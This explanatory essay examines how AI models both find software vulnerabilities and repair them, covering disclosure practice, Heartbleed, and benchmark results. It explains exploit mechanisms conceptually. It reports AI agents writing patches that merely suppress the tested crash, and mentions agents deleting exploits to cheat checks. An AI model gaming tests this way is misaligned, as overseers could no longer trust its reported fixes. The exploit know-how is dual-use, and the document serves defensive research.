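# The dual use of AI skill in finding exploits and designing fixes

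## What is involved in finding an exploit and designing a fix?

Some mistakes in software let a stranger make a program do what its owner did not intend. Such a mistake is called a *vulnerability*, and a change that removes it is called a *patch*, or fix. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read and write code can now find vulnerabilities and draft patches. This skill is *dual use*, meaning that it can serve both harmful and protective ends. A model that can repair a flaw can usually find it too, and can often show how somebody could abuse it. A hospital that wants to repair its software may therefore make much the same requests of a model as a gang that wants to hold the hospital to ransom.

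In a hypothetical online shop, each customer's invoice has a web address ending in the invoice number. The program checks that the visitor has logged in, but its programmer forgot to check that the invoice belongs to that visitor, so any customer who changes the number in the address can read a stranger's invoice. The missing check is the vulnerability. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect, such as a script that fetches every invoice in the shop. A tester who only wants to show the shop that the vulnerability is real needs just two accounts of her own and a screenshot showing the other's invoice while logged in to one. A minimal exploit made for this purpose is a *proof of concept*.

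The repair might take a single line that compares the invoice's owner with the visitor. Somebody still has to check the pages for refunds and delivery addresses for the same omission, and make sure that the shop's accountants, who need to open other people's invoices, can still do so. A good patch therefore requires some idea of how the whole program should behave, while an exploit needs only one place where it misbehaves. Largely for this reason, the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, doubts that AI systems will patch flaws as easily as they find them. Daniel Stenberg (2026) seems to disagree in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Stenberg maintains curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations, and finds that the fix is usually quick, but that it takes hours or days to work out whether a reported flaw is real and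 whether it matters for security. The two are probably describing different software. Curl's developers run many automatic tests and soon learn whether a change has broken anything, while much of what worries Schneier is old software that no security team looks after.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw enters a program when a programmer writes it or adds a component that already contains it. Stenberg points out that modern software is built on many layers of open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. One mistake can therefore be in thousands of products, sometimes for years, before anybody notices.

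Somebody then finds the flaw, perhaps the maker's own engineer, an independent researcher, a criminal or an intelligence service. What happens next depends on whether the finder reports it or keeps it secret. A vulnerability with no available patch is a *zero-day*. People use the word mainly for flaws that attackers already exploit, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts only those. Their group at Google recorded 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The true numbers are presumably higher, because the count covers only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. For the first time, the group traced more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups. Criminals use zero-days too. Intruders were exploiting Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before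 a patch existed, and executives at numerous organisations later received extortion emails.

A finder who reports a flaw usually follows *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the software's maker privately and publishing after a patch or an agreed delay. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated such reports since 1988, describes a process of gathering information from finders, sharing it with the people who need it, and telling the public about flaws and remedies. An analyst first checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others. The maker then develops and tests a remedy, and after it is announced, whoever runs the software applies it. Some people call this "responsible" disclosure, but CERT/CC advises against the word because vendors called finders irresponsible for publishing without a patch, and finders said the same of vendors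 who took too long to write one.

A private report gives a slow vendor little reason to hurry, so many finders attach a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to make a fix available to users. If they do, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix; otherwise, it publishes on day 90.

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users only if nobody else finds it in that time. Anthropic, an AI company that reports flaws its models discover, no longer expects that. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, for reports from January 2027. Anthropic's stated reasons are that different models are increasingly likely to find the same bug, and that models now help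 write the fixes. It will negotiate where repairs take longer, as in critical infrastructure. There is some outside evidence of rediscovery. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a security firm's critical tally of Anthropic's public ledger, shows the entries marked as duplicates rising from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November. The suddenness of the increase is probably due in part to Anthropic updating the ledger in batches.

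Some people have begun to doubt the value of keeping flaws secret. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which weakens any embargo on the details (article summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more people can help to assess and fix them, according to Patrick Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Over 90 per cent of the submissions in recent years fell below high severity.

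A vulnerability that is public and patched, but still open wherever nobody has installed the patch, is called an *N-day*. Tim Willis (2025) of Project Zero notes that a flaw in a component is fixed for end users only when they download and install the update. First, the company that built the component into its product has to adopt the component maker's patch and pass it on, which can take a long time. Large organisations add a further delay by testing updates before installing them, because an update can break the systems they depend on. Schneier notes that some devices cannot be patched at all.

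Attackers use the delay. Charrier and colleagues saw less time pass between the disclosure of N-days and their widespread exploitation by several groups. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck figures showing that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of published flaws, a share that has held steady. But some attacks start much sooner than the 80-day median. The security firm CrowdStrike found that where a proof of concept was public, 88 per cent of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.

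A defender with a long list of patches therefore has to guess which flaws belong to the 1.4 per cent. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to sort flaws by whether the affected system faces the internet, whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. In the worst case, agencies have three days to install the patch. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch was installed, because patching does not remove an intruder.

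### Older tools with two uses

Defenders and intruders shared tools long before language models. On 5 April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, free to anyone on the internet. It probed a network's machines for well-known weaknesses and reported them without exploiting them. For each type of problem, it offered a tutorial on the danger and the remedy. The Independent wrote that the program would give malicious hackers enormous power, and cited an industry newspaper that compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". The same article acknowledged that every flaw on SATAN's list was already public. But that information had been hard to find and collate, and SATAN reduced the effort by packaging it with a scanner. CERT/CC (1995) warned that wide distribution and ease of use would invite unintended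 uses.

Farmer and Venema had anticipated this. *What SATAN Is* (1995), their statement from a month before the release, calls the program a "two-edged sword" and adds that intruders already had far more capable tools. Farmer and Venema had those tools too, but chose not to release them. This was an early attempt to separate detection and advice from working attacks within a dual-use skill.

Metasploit, which the programmer H. D. Moore released in 2003, is a free collection of working exploits that users run through a common set of commands. Security staff run it against their own systems to learn whether a weakness matters in practice, and intruders can run the same exploits against other people's systems.

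Fuzzing is a cruder method. A fuzzer feeds a program a very large number of random inputs until one makes it crash. This requires no understanding of the program, and the input that causes the crash can be the start of either a bug report or an exploit. Stenberg lists round-the-clock fuzzing among the measures that protect curl. Anyone else can also download curl and fuzz it, so the project's best protection is to fuzz it first and fix the bugs found.

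### What language models changed

Each of those tools did a narrow job. A fuzzer cannot explain a crash, and SATAN could recognise only the problems on its list. A language model, trained on enormous quantities of text and code, can read an unfamiliar program, suggest where it is weak, write the exploit and draft the patch. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) observes that general-purpose models excel at finding vulnerabilities without being built for that purpose. Farmer and Venema could decide which tools to release, but a company that sells a good coding model is already distributing much of the skill. The models improved quickly. Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards for reported flaws on 1 February 2026, after a flood of AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. By the autumn, reports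 were again arriving in large numbers and most were technically sound, though they were still often wrong about whether a bug endangered anyone and rarely contained a fix.

Attackers also have access to this skill. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) cited growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups used AI to assist their operations. In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, and the group planned to use it on a mass scale. Mistakes in the group's implementation probably interfered with that plan. Google told the vendor, which issued a patch, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented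 the attack. Google also uses AI for defense, with Big Sleep to find flaws and CodeMender to repair them.

In late 2026 the bottleneck is repair. The number of vulnerabilities published in the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, date the increase from April, when Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software with it. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly batch in July. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches, and a run of outages in November, at Apple and the US aviation regulator among others, suggested that hasty patching was breaking things. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic had found 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, of which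 629 had a confirmed patch by the end of November. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, thinks the wave of patches may have peaked. Most of the newly discovered flaws have not led to attacks, but the share exploited has held steady at 1.4 per cent, so the number exploited has roughly doubled along with the total.

### Three ways to keep the repairs and lose the attacks

Developers could try to build a model that can repair software but cannot attack it, either by keeping material about attacks out of the training data or by removing the ability after training. This works only to the extent that repairing and attacking require different knowledge.

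Another approach is to leave the skill in the model but restrict what people may ask or who may ask it. A *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that reads both requests and the model's answers, can block those it classifies as dangerous. *Differential access* gives vetted defenders earlier or fuller use of a capable model than other people get.

The remaining answer, *differential technology development*, is to speed up work on protective technology so that patches and safer code arrive before attacks do. This approach assumes that attackers will eventually obtain the skill, and its success depends on how fast defenders can write, test and install repairs.

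## Which steps do attackers and defenders share?

Attackers and defenders both start by reading the program, guessing where it might fail, trying an input to see whether it does, and working out why. An attacker then has to turn the failure into something useful (such as a stolen password), make the exploit work on other people's machines, and use it to break into a network. A defender has to remove the cause without breaking anything that works, look for the same mistake elsewhere, test the patch, and get people to install it.

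| Step | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Yes | Yes |
| Guess where it fails | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm the failure | Yes | Yes |
| Find the cause | Far enough to trigger the failure | Far enough to remove it |
| Turn the failure into a useful effect | Yes | Only to show how serious the flaw is |
| Make the exploit reliable | Yes | No |
| Carry out an intrusion | Yes | No, apart from authorised tests |
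| Remove the cause and keep proper behaviour | No | Yes |
| Find sibling flaws | Only if somebody fixes the first one | Yes |
| Test the patch | No | Yes |
| Get the patch installed | No | Yes |

Both sides look for the cause, but the defender usually has to look further. A program often crashes some distance from the mistake that caused the crash. An attacker who knows which inputs cause the crash may know enough to continue, while a defender has to trace the failure back to its origin. This is hard for AI systems. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 flaws that an AI repair agent had failed to fix in ten attempts. For nine, the agent never found or examined the right place in the code. For another nine, it looked at the right line but then edited something else. For the remaining six, it stayed on the right line but wrote patches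 that would not compile or did not stop the crash.

Attackers and defenders both use proofs of concept. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), a survey of how AI changes each stage of attack and defence, places tests of whether a model can write a proof of concept under "weaponization", the second stage of an attack. It also lists this skill among defenders' methods of triage, the work of deciding which reported flaws are real and which are urgent.

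### Heartbleed, step by step

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections for websites, mail servers and other services. A computer sometimes needs to check that the computer at the other end of an open connection is still there. Under the IETF's *RFC 6520*, the internet standard for this check, it sends a "heartbeat" request containing a short piece of data and a number giving the length of that data. The other computer should reply with the same data.

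If a sender claimed to have sent more data than it had, OpenSSL's code copied the data into its reply and then kept copying whatever came next in its own memory until it reached the claimed length. OpenSSL (2014) described the mistake as a missing bounds check, meaning that the program never tested whether it was about to read past the end of what it had received. A single reply could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of memory, which might include passwords or the private key that protects a website's encrypted traffic.

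The code containing the Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's 1.0.1 series, first released in March 2012, and anyone could read it. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April, and OpenSSL published a patch five days later. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24 to 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable.

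Durumeric and colleagues wanted to find which sites still had the flaw without exploiting it. They sent a malformed request that a correct program ignores. Vulnerable versions answered with only random filler, so the researchers could identify them without seeing any server's memory, though not every flaw can be tested this way.

An attacker had more to do, because the reply contained whatever was in that part of the memory and the sender could not choose it. At first it was unclear whether anyone could get a private key this way. By 12 April at least two researchers had done so, from a server that the internet company Cloudflare had set up as a challenge. In the same week an intruder used the flaw to take the social insurance numbers of 900 people from the Canada Revenue Agency. For most flaws, these attacker-only steps take far more skill. Heartbleed was unusually dangerous partly because,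 as Durumeric and colleagues write, it was simple to understand and exploit.

The fix discards a request if its stated length is too large for the data that arrived. OpenSSL handled heartbeats in two places, one for ordinary connections and one for a variant of the protocol that sends separate packets, and both lacked this check. An attacker needed only one of them, so a patch had to fix both. Other software had also copied the code. BoringSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* records the same fix in Google's version of OpenSSL.

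The patch also had to keep legitimate heartbeat requests working. OpenSSL suggested that people who could not upgrade at once rebuild the library with heartbeats switched off. Losing the feature was tolerable because hardly anyone used it. A hospital could not switch off its prescription system to remove a flaw in it.

Installing the patch was the slowest part. Within 48 hours the 500 most popular sites were safe, but progress stalled after about two weeks. Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers began notifying the operators of machines that were still vulnerable, which raised the rate of patching among them by 47 per cent. Almost two months after the announcement, 3 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Even a patched site could be in danger if somebody had already taken its private key. Of the sites that were still vulnerable two days after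 the announcement, only 10 per cent replaced their certificates, the digital documents tied to those keys, within the next month, and 14 per cent of the sites that did so kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

### Some input and every input

An exploit shows that a program does something harmful for at least one input, which a single run can prove. A fix should prevent the flaw from causing harm for any input, and the repaired program should still give the right answer to every legitimate one. Test runs can prove this only if they cover every possible input, which is infeasible for most programs.

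For Heartbleed, a person can settle the second claim by reasoning: whatever number the sender states, either it fits the data that arrived or the program drops the request. Few repairs are that simple, so developers rely on tests. These typically rerun the known exploit and the project's own tests, and perhaps try some variations of the exploit. Wang and colleagues describe such tests as "complete but not sound", meaning that a good patch should pass, but a bad one that leaves the flaw reachable by another route may pass too.

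*PatchBench* (2026), a set of repair tasks for AI agents, includes an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which an interpreter carries out. The compiler sometimes packed a function's arguments inconsistently, and the interpreter then read beyond the end of its data. The human developers corrected the compiler, whereas an AI agent added a guard to one of the several routines that read the arguments. The agent's patch stopped the crash in the proof of concept and so passed the test, but the compiler went on producing faulty instructions. Some of these never cause a crash, so a test that looks for crashes cannot detect them.

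This matters for training as well as testing. Developers often train models by reinforcement, letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the successful attempts. A computer can usually judge an exploit by running it. The easy equivalent for a patch is to check that the known exploit no longer works and the project's tests pass. *PatchBench* warns that checking against a single proof of concept rewards patches that merely suppress the crash. It tested finished agents, but using the same signal in training would presumably teach models to write such patches. A model trained on both tasks with automatic rewards might therefore become better at attacking than at repairing, even if its developer wanted the opposite.

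*PatchBench* improves on basic tests by adding related crashing inputs, to check that the error is gone, and harmless ones, to check that the program still behaves correctly. It also favours flaws whose human fix is far from the crash, so that an agent cannot succeed just by editing the code around it. But some differences show up only when an expert reads the patch. Wang and colleagues compared their own repair agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex, and three kinds of automatic test did not distinguish between the two. Human experts then judged 144 pairs of patches without knowing which agent had written which. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 pairs and Codex's in 39, and rated the other 37 equal. Such reviews are slow and expensive, so they are hard to use as a training signal.

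People often make the same argument about whole organisations, saying that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to block them all. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) questions how much this matters in practice. It reports on contests in which AI agents defended their own servers while attacking their opponents'. When a defence counted only if the server also stayed available, the difference between how often defences and break-ins succeeded was not statistically significant. The paper calls this near-parity, though a non-significant difference can also mean that there was too little data to detect one. The contests also leave out the defender's slowest step, which is waiting for organisations such as hospitals to install updates, sometimes for months.

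### Why defenders need working exploits

A maintainer who receives a report has to decide whether the flaw is real, which takes Daniel Stenberg's team at curl hours or days. A proof of concept can settle much of that question in minutes. It can also help to find the cause. Kumushi starts with one crashing input and spends up to twelve hours generating variations that still crash the program. It then checks which parts of the code ran before each crash. A part that ran before many of the crashes is more likely to contain the cause than one that ran before only one.

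The defender needs the proof of concept again after writing the patch. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) divides repair into locating the flaw, writing the patch and validating it. In validation, the proof of concept serves as the security test, and the project's ordinary tests check that everything else still works. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) is slightly stricter, requiring the exploit to work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again once the patch is removed. The last run guards against mistaking a broken test set-up for a successful patch. All 23 patches in its small trial passed, but the paper acknowledges that this is weak evidence of their quality, because the trial did not measure whether the patches were complete or whether a maintainer would accept them.

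*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) goes further by attacking the program again after it has been patched. It uses two AI agents. The first receives a description of a flaw and writes a working exploit, and the second changes the program until that exploit fails. The first agent then looks for a different exploit of the same flaw that gets past the patch. If it finds one, the second agent must block that too, and the cycle repeats for up to four rounds. A separate program judges the agents' work by running every exploit. It also prevents cheating, such as deleting the exploit that a patch is supposed to stop.

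That program can return three verdicts: the exploit worked, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. Durumeric and colleagues' Heartbleed scanner lacked the third. It counted a site as safe whenever the test timed out, so it missed between 6.5 and 10.5 per cent of cases.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tried the system on 101 known flaws, 60 in Java programs and 41 in programs written in C or C++. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. A developer who stopped at the usual test would have accepted all 41 patches. The true share of incomplete patches could be lower, because the system rejects exact repeats but does not check whether a new exploit is really a different attack, so some may be the same attack in another form. It could also be higher, because the agent may have missed exploits in the other runs. The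 main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Across four models from different developers, the share of runs with another exploit ranged from 31 to 47 per cent. These figures cannot be used to rank the models as attackers, because each model attacked its own patches, and a high figure could mean a strong attacker or a weak repairer.

Giving the repairing agent one working exploit, rather than only a description of the flaw, produced no statistically detectable improvement in the final patches. This is partly because runs that ended without an acceptable patch scored zero, and some runs never got as far as a working exploit. In one case the exploit made the patch worse, because the agent repaired the path it had been shown and missed others that it closed when working from the description alone. Attacking again after the patch was written did produce a detectable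 improvement. The full procedure cost about two dollars per flaw, compared with 45 cents for a single attempt at repair.

Human programmers leave gaps in their fixes too. The researchers wrote further exploits by hand and found some that still worked after the official fix. In 14 cases the project's developers eventually closed the same gap, typically after about two years. The longest delay was nine and a half years, in plexus-utils, a Java library that can unpack archives. Its developers added a check in 2016 to stop an archive from writing files outside the chosen folder, but the check compared folder names letter by letter and could mistake a neighbouring folder for the right one. Another nine gaps were still open when the researchers looked. They reported these to the projects and withheld the exploits.

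A model that could not write exploits would also be worse at checking repairs. But an exploit used for this purpose only has to show the harmful effect once, on an isolated copy of the program. It does not have to work on a stranger's machine, escape notice, or help anyone move through a company's network. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe their method as testing and do not claim to prove that a patch is complete. Their method narrows but does not close the gap between showing that a patch works on some inputs and showing that it works on every input.

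### Which side gains from each step

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin, who had previously assessed Claude Mythos Preview's abilities with the research group Epoch AI, asks who benefits as AI gets better at each part of the work. He expects vulnerability discovery to favour defenders eventually, because AI may let them find and remove most flaws before attackers can use them. But he expects 2026 and 2027 to be rough, because publishing a patch reveals the flaw to attackers, and many users install patches late or never.

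The next part is exploit development, writing a working exploit for a known flaw away from any victim's network. Chauvin thinks this mostly favours attackers. He notes that about 4,000 flaws published in 2025 had the highest severity rating, while the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack grew by only about 240. He attributes the gap mainly to attackers' lack of time, and expects it to disappear once AI supplies the labour. So far, however, the share of published flaws that attackers exploit has held steady.

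Chauvin allows one exception, for proofs of concept, because they help maintainers confirm reports and help organisations with tens of thousands of unpatched flaws decide which to deal with first. Results from Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest that the exception should be wider, because defenders also need exploits to check whether their patches work.

Chauvin thinks live intrusion, in which someone breaks into a working network and moves around inside it, favours attackers most strongly. Skilled intruders have had to concentrate on the most profitable victims. If AI agents do the work, a dentist's office or a small charity may become worth attacking. Better code will eventually leave fewer flaws to exploit, but he thinks AI intrusions could remain a problem for much longer. He has not yet explained how defences might counter them, so this is the least complete part of his forecast.

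Policy researchers took an existing list of offensive capabilities and proposed a defensive counterpart for each, to help AI developers decide who should have access to which skills.

| Attacker's capability | Defender's counterpart |
|---|---|
| Gathering information about targets | Monitoring threats and one's own systems |
| Building attack tools and malware | Building and automating security tools |
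| Using tools to carry out an operation | Running security tools and controls |
| Staying hidden during and after an attack | Detecting intruders and responding to them |
| Getting in, through software flaws or by deceiving people | Writing secure software and removing weaknesses |

The researchers conclude that the two columns overlap considerably and are often similarly useful to both sides. Automated penetration testing, for example, finds weak points for whoever runs it. But the relationship varies by row. Building tools takes much the same skill on either side. Hiding and detecting are opposed skills, although a person who learns one also learns something about the other.

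The table differs most from Chauvin's forecast in its last row, which groups finding flaws, exploiting them and deceiving people as one offensive capability. His forecast depends on separating the first two. The table is therefore too coarse for a developer deciding what to remove from a model. Removing all of "getting in" would also remove the ability to discover vulnerabilities, the skill Chauvin expects to help defenders most.

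## Is AI better at exploiting software or at repairing it?

A developer who wants a model to repair software but not attack it needs to know how good models already are at each. Researchers measure this with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. They usually test *agents*, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands and edit files. Since 2025, four benchmarks have tested both attack and repair. Agents did better at repair in SEC-bench and CyberGym-E2E, and better at attack in EVMbench. In BountyBench, whether they did better at attack or repair depended on the software around the model.

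### Attack and repair side by side

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 flaws from 25 real systems. Each flaw had earned its finder a reward, from $10 to $30,485. In both the exploit and patch tasks, an agent received the details of a flaw. In the exploit task, it had to write an exploit that worked on the vulnerable program and failed on the patched one. In the patch task, it had to change the program so that the researchers' exploit failed while the program's tests still passed. One flaw closely resembles the missing check in the invoice shop. Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete somebody else's project, and an agent repaired this by adding one condition to a database command.

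The researchers tested eight agents and allowed three attempts per task. They tested two models twice, once with only a command line and once inside a commercial coding tool.

| Model | Software around it | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Command line | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | Codex | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Command line | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |

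The coding tool raised o3's patch score by 55 points and its exploit score by 10. It raised Claude's patch score by 27.5 points but lowered its exploit score by 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with patches but not necessarily with exploits. The command-line agents were also limited to 50 steps and could read only a little text at each, which may explain part of the difference. Safety training may explain some of it, since o3 inside Codex refused to continue 14 per cent of the time. Finding a flaw without any hint was far harder than exploiting or patching a known one, and the best agent succeeded in 12.5 per cent of tasks. All of these models are now well out of date.

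EVMbench, a benchmark OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm, covers *smart contracts*, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money automatically. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it contains 117 flaws from 40 security audits. An exploit succeeds if it drains the contract's money on a private test blockchain, and a patch succeeds if it stops the exploit without breaking the contract's intended functions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent on exploits, up from 33.3 per cent for GPT-5 about six months earlier. It patched 41.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, which gives the launch figures for a set of 120 flaws. The best agent at detection, Claude Opus 4.6, found 45.6 per cent.

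OpenAI thinks AI agents working on smart contracts do best at exploits because the goal is explicit and an agent can keep trying until it has drained the funds. An agent looking for flaws sometimes stops after finding one, and an agent writing a patch has to remove a subtle flaw without breaking the contract's functionality.

Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that the exploit score covers only a selected subset of the flaws. They left patching out of their own tests because EVMbench's data suggested that patching is hard mostly because the flaws are hard to detect. If so, the patching score of 41.5 per cent measures skill at finding flaws as much as skill at fixing them. Hints also raise exploit scores. One agent's rose from 65.2 to 95.7 per cent when a human supplied some context. OpenZeppelin (2026), a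 firm that audits smart contracts, found at least four flaws in the set that were labelled "high severity" but that nobody could exploit in practice.

Peng and colleagues then tested agents on 22 real thefts that took place after mid-February 2026. Every model in the study had been released by then, so none could have learned about the thefts in training. Each agent received a copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the theft and had to finish with a profit. Five agents tried all 22 cases, and all 110 attempts failed, although the best agent at detection identified 65 per cent of the flaws. This is good evidence that agents were less able to exploit live contracts than their results on curated tasks had suggested. But the experiments ended on 8 March 2026, and later models may well do better.

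*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the opposite ranking to EVMbench. It tested three agent frameworks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 200 known flaws in C and C++ programs. One task was to write a working proof of concept, and the best framework at this succeeded for 18.0 per cent of the flaws. The best at repair patched 34.0 per cent. For a proof of concept, the agent had to work out the exact bytes that would crash the program in the right place, which the researchers think is hard for models trained mostly on text. For a patch, the agent received a finished proof of concept and only had to produce a program that compiled and no longer crashed on it, with no check that the program still did its job.

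*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the four, with 920 flaws from 139 projects. It covers only memory errors in C and C++, the class that includes Heartbleed. It tested each agent in two ways. In the patch-only version, the agent received a proof of concept and a crash report. In the end-to-end version, it received only the project and had to find a flaw, trigger it with an input, and patch it within 90 minutes and a $10 budget. A patch succeeded if it stopped the crash and the project's own tests still passed.

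GPT-5.4 patched 87.1 per cent of the flaws when it was given the proof of concept. When given no information about a flaw, it found and triggered one in 67.9 per cent of the tasks, and found, triggered and patched one in 65.9 per cent of all tasks. It therefore produced an acceptable patch for 97 per cent of the flaws it found, compared with 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates slightly overstate the agents' patching ability, because an agent that finds its own flaw can choose an easy one. Only about a third of GPT-5.4's successful patches also fixed the flaw that the researchers had in mind.

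Removing the $10 spending limit greatly improved Claude Opus 4.6's results at finding flaws but barely changed its results at fixing them. The share of tasks in which it found and triggered a flaw rose from 39.7 to 66.3 per cent, while its patch-only score rose from 84.1 to 85.8 per cent.

| Benchmark | Best attack score | Best patch score | What the patching agent received |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues | 67.5% (exploit a described flaw) | 90.0% | Details of the flaw |
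| SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues | 18.0% (trigger a described flaw) | 34.0% | Description and proof of concept |
| EVMbench, OpenAI and The Decoder | 71.0% (drain the money) | 41.5% | The contract's code |
| CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues | 67.9% (find and trigger any flaw) | 87.1% | Proof of concept and crash report |

The meaning of "attack" differs greatly between these benchmarks. In EVMbench, the agent has to take the money. In CyberGym-E2E, an agent that crashes a program has shown that a flaw exists, but it would usually need to do much more before it could steal anything.

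### What a score of 97.3 per cent measures

Repair scores have risen quickly since then. SEC-bench now has 300 tasks, and *PatchBench* reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3 per cent of them under the original check. *PatchBench* gives two reasons to doubt that this makes automatic repair of known memory errors a solved problem. The models may remember the published patches, and the check uses only one proof of concept.

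The flaws in SEC-bench and their fixes are public, and the fixes probably appear in the models' training data. To look for signs of copying, the researchers checked each agent's patch against the human one, comparing both the changed code and the structure of the code around it and ignoring trivial differences such as comments. On average, 25 per cent of the agents' patches were nearly the same as the human patch. When the models saw only the vulnerable code and could not explore the project, the average was 11 per cent.

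This is suggestive, but a near-identical patch does not prove that the model remembered it. A missing bounds check often has one obvious repair that two programmers could write independently. *PatchBench* suggests that seeing the whole project prompts the model's memory, but the extra context could also help the model work out the right answer. Other evidence on memory is mixed. Shi and colleagues compared success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended and found no statistically significant difference. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were almost equal, at 19.4 and 18.8 per cent. For GPT-5.2 they were 21.7 and 13.0 per cent, but there may have been too few recent flaws to tell whether that drop was real.

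The doubt about the check is better supported. When one of these programs crashes, a diagnostic tool lists the functions that were running at the time. Codex changed a function on that list in 81 per cent of its patches. In 92 of the tasks, the human developers had made their repair outside the listed functions, but Codex's patches still changed a listed function 64 per cent of the time. Some of these patches may be sound repairs in an unusual place, but many resemble the mruby patch, which stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

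In each of the researchers' own 213 tasks, the repair belonged somewhere other than where the program crashed. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised patch would no longer fit. A patch had to stop the known crash and, typically, a few dozen related ones. The patched program also had to pass the project's own tests and give the same output on harmless inputs as a version with a reference patch that the researchers had checked by hand.

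| Agent | Stops the known proof of concept | Also stops related crashes | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Judging patches by a single proof of concept inflated the success rate across eleven agents by a factor of 1.83. It also gave the wrong ranking of agents. GPT-5 stopped far more of the known crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced slightly fewer correct patches.

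The new tasks are meant to be harder than SEC-bench's, but Codex stopped the known crash almost equally often on both, in 97.2 per cent of cases on the new tasks and 97.3 per cent on SEC-bench. Its success rate on the new tasks fell to 59.2 per cent when the same patches faced extra checks, so those checks must account for the drop. The rate on SEC-bench would presumably stay above 59 per cent under the same checks, because many of its flaws can be repaired close to the crash.

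Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the known crash but failed a stricter check. Just over half of these added a guard that was too narrow. In rdkit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into other arrays. Other patches were too drastic. An agent called Buttercup stopped a crash in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block that read the details of encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent. All eleven agents failed on 67 of the 213 tasks.

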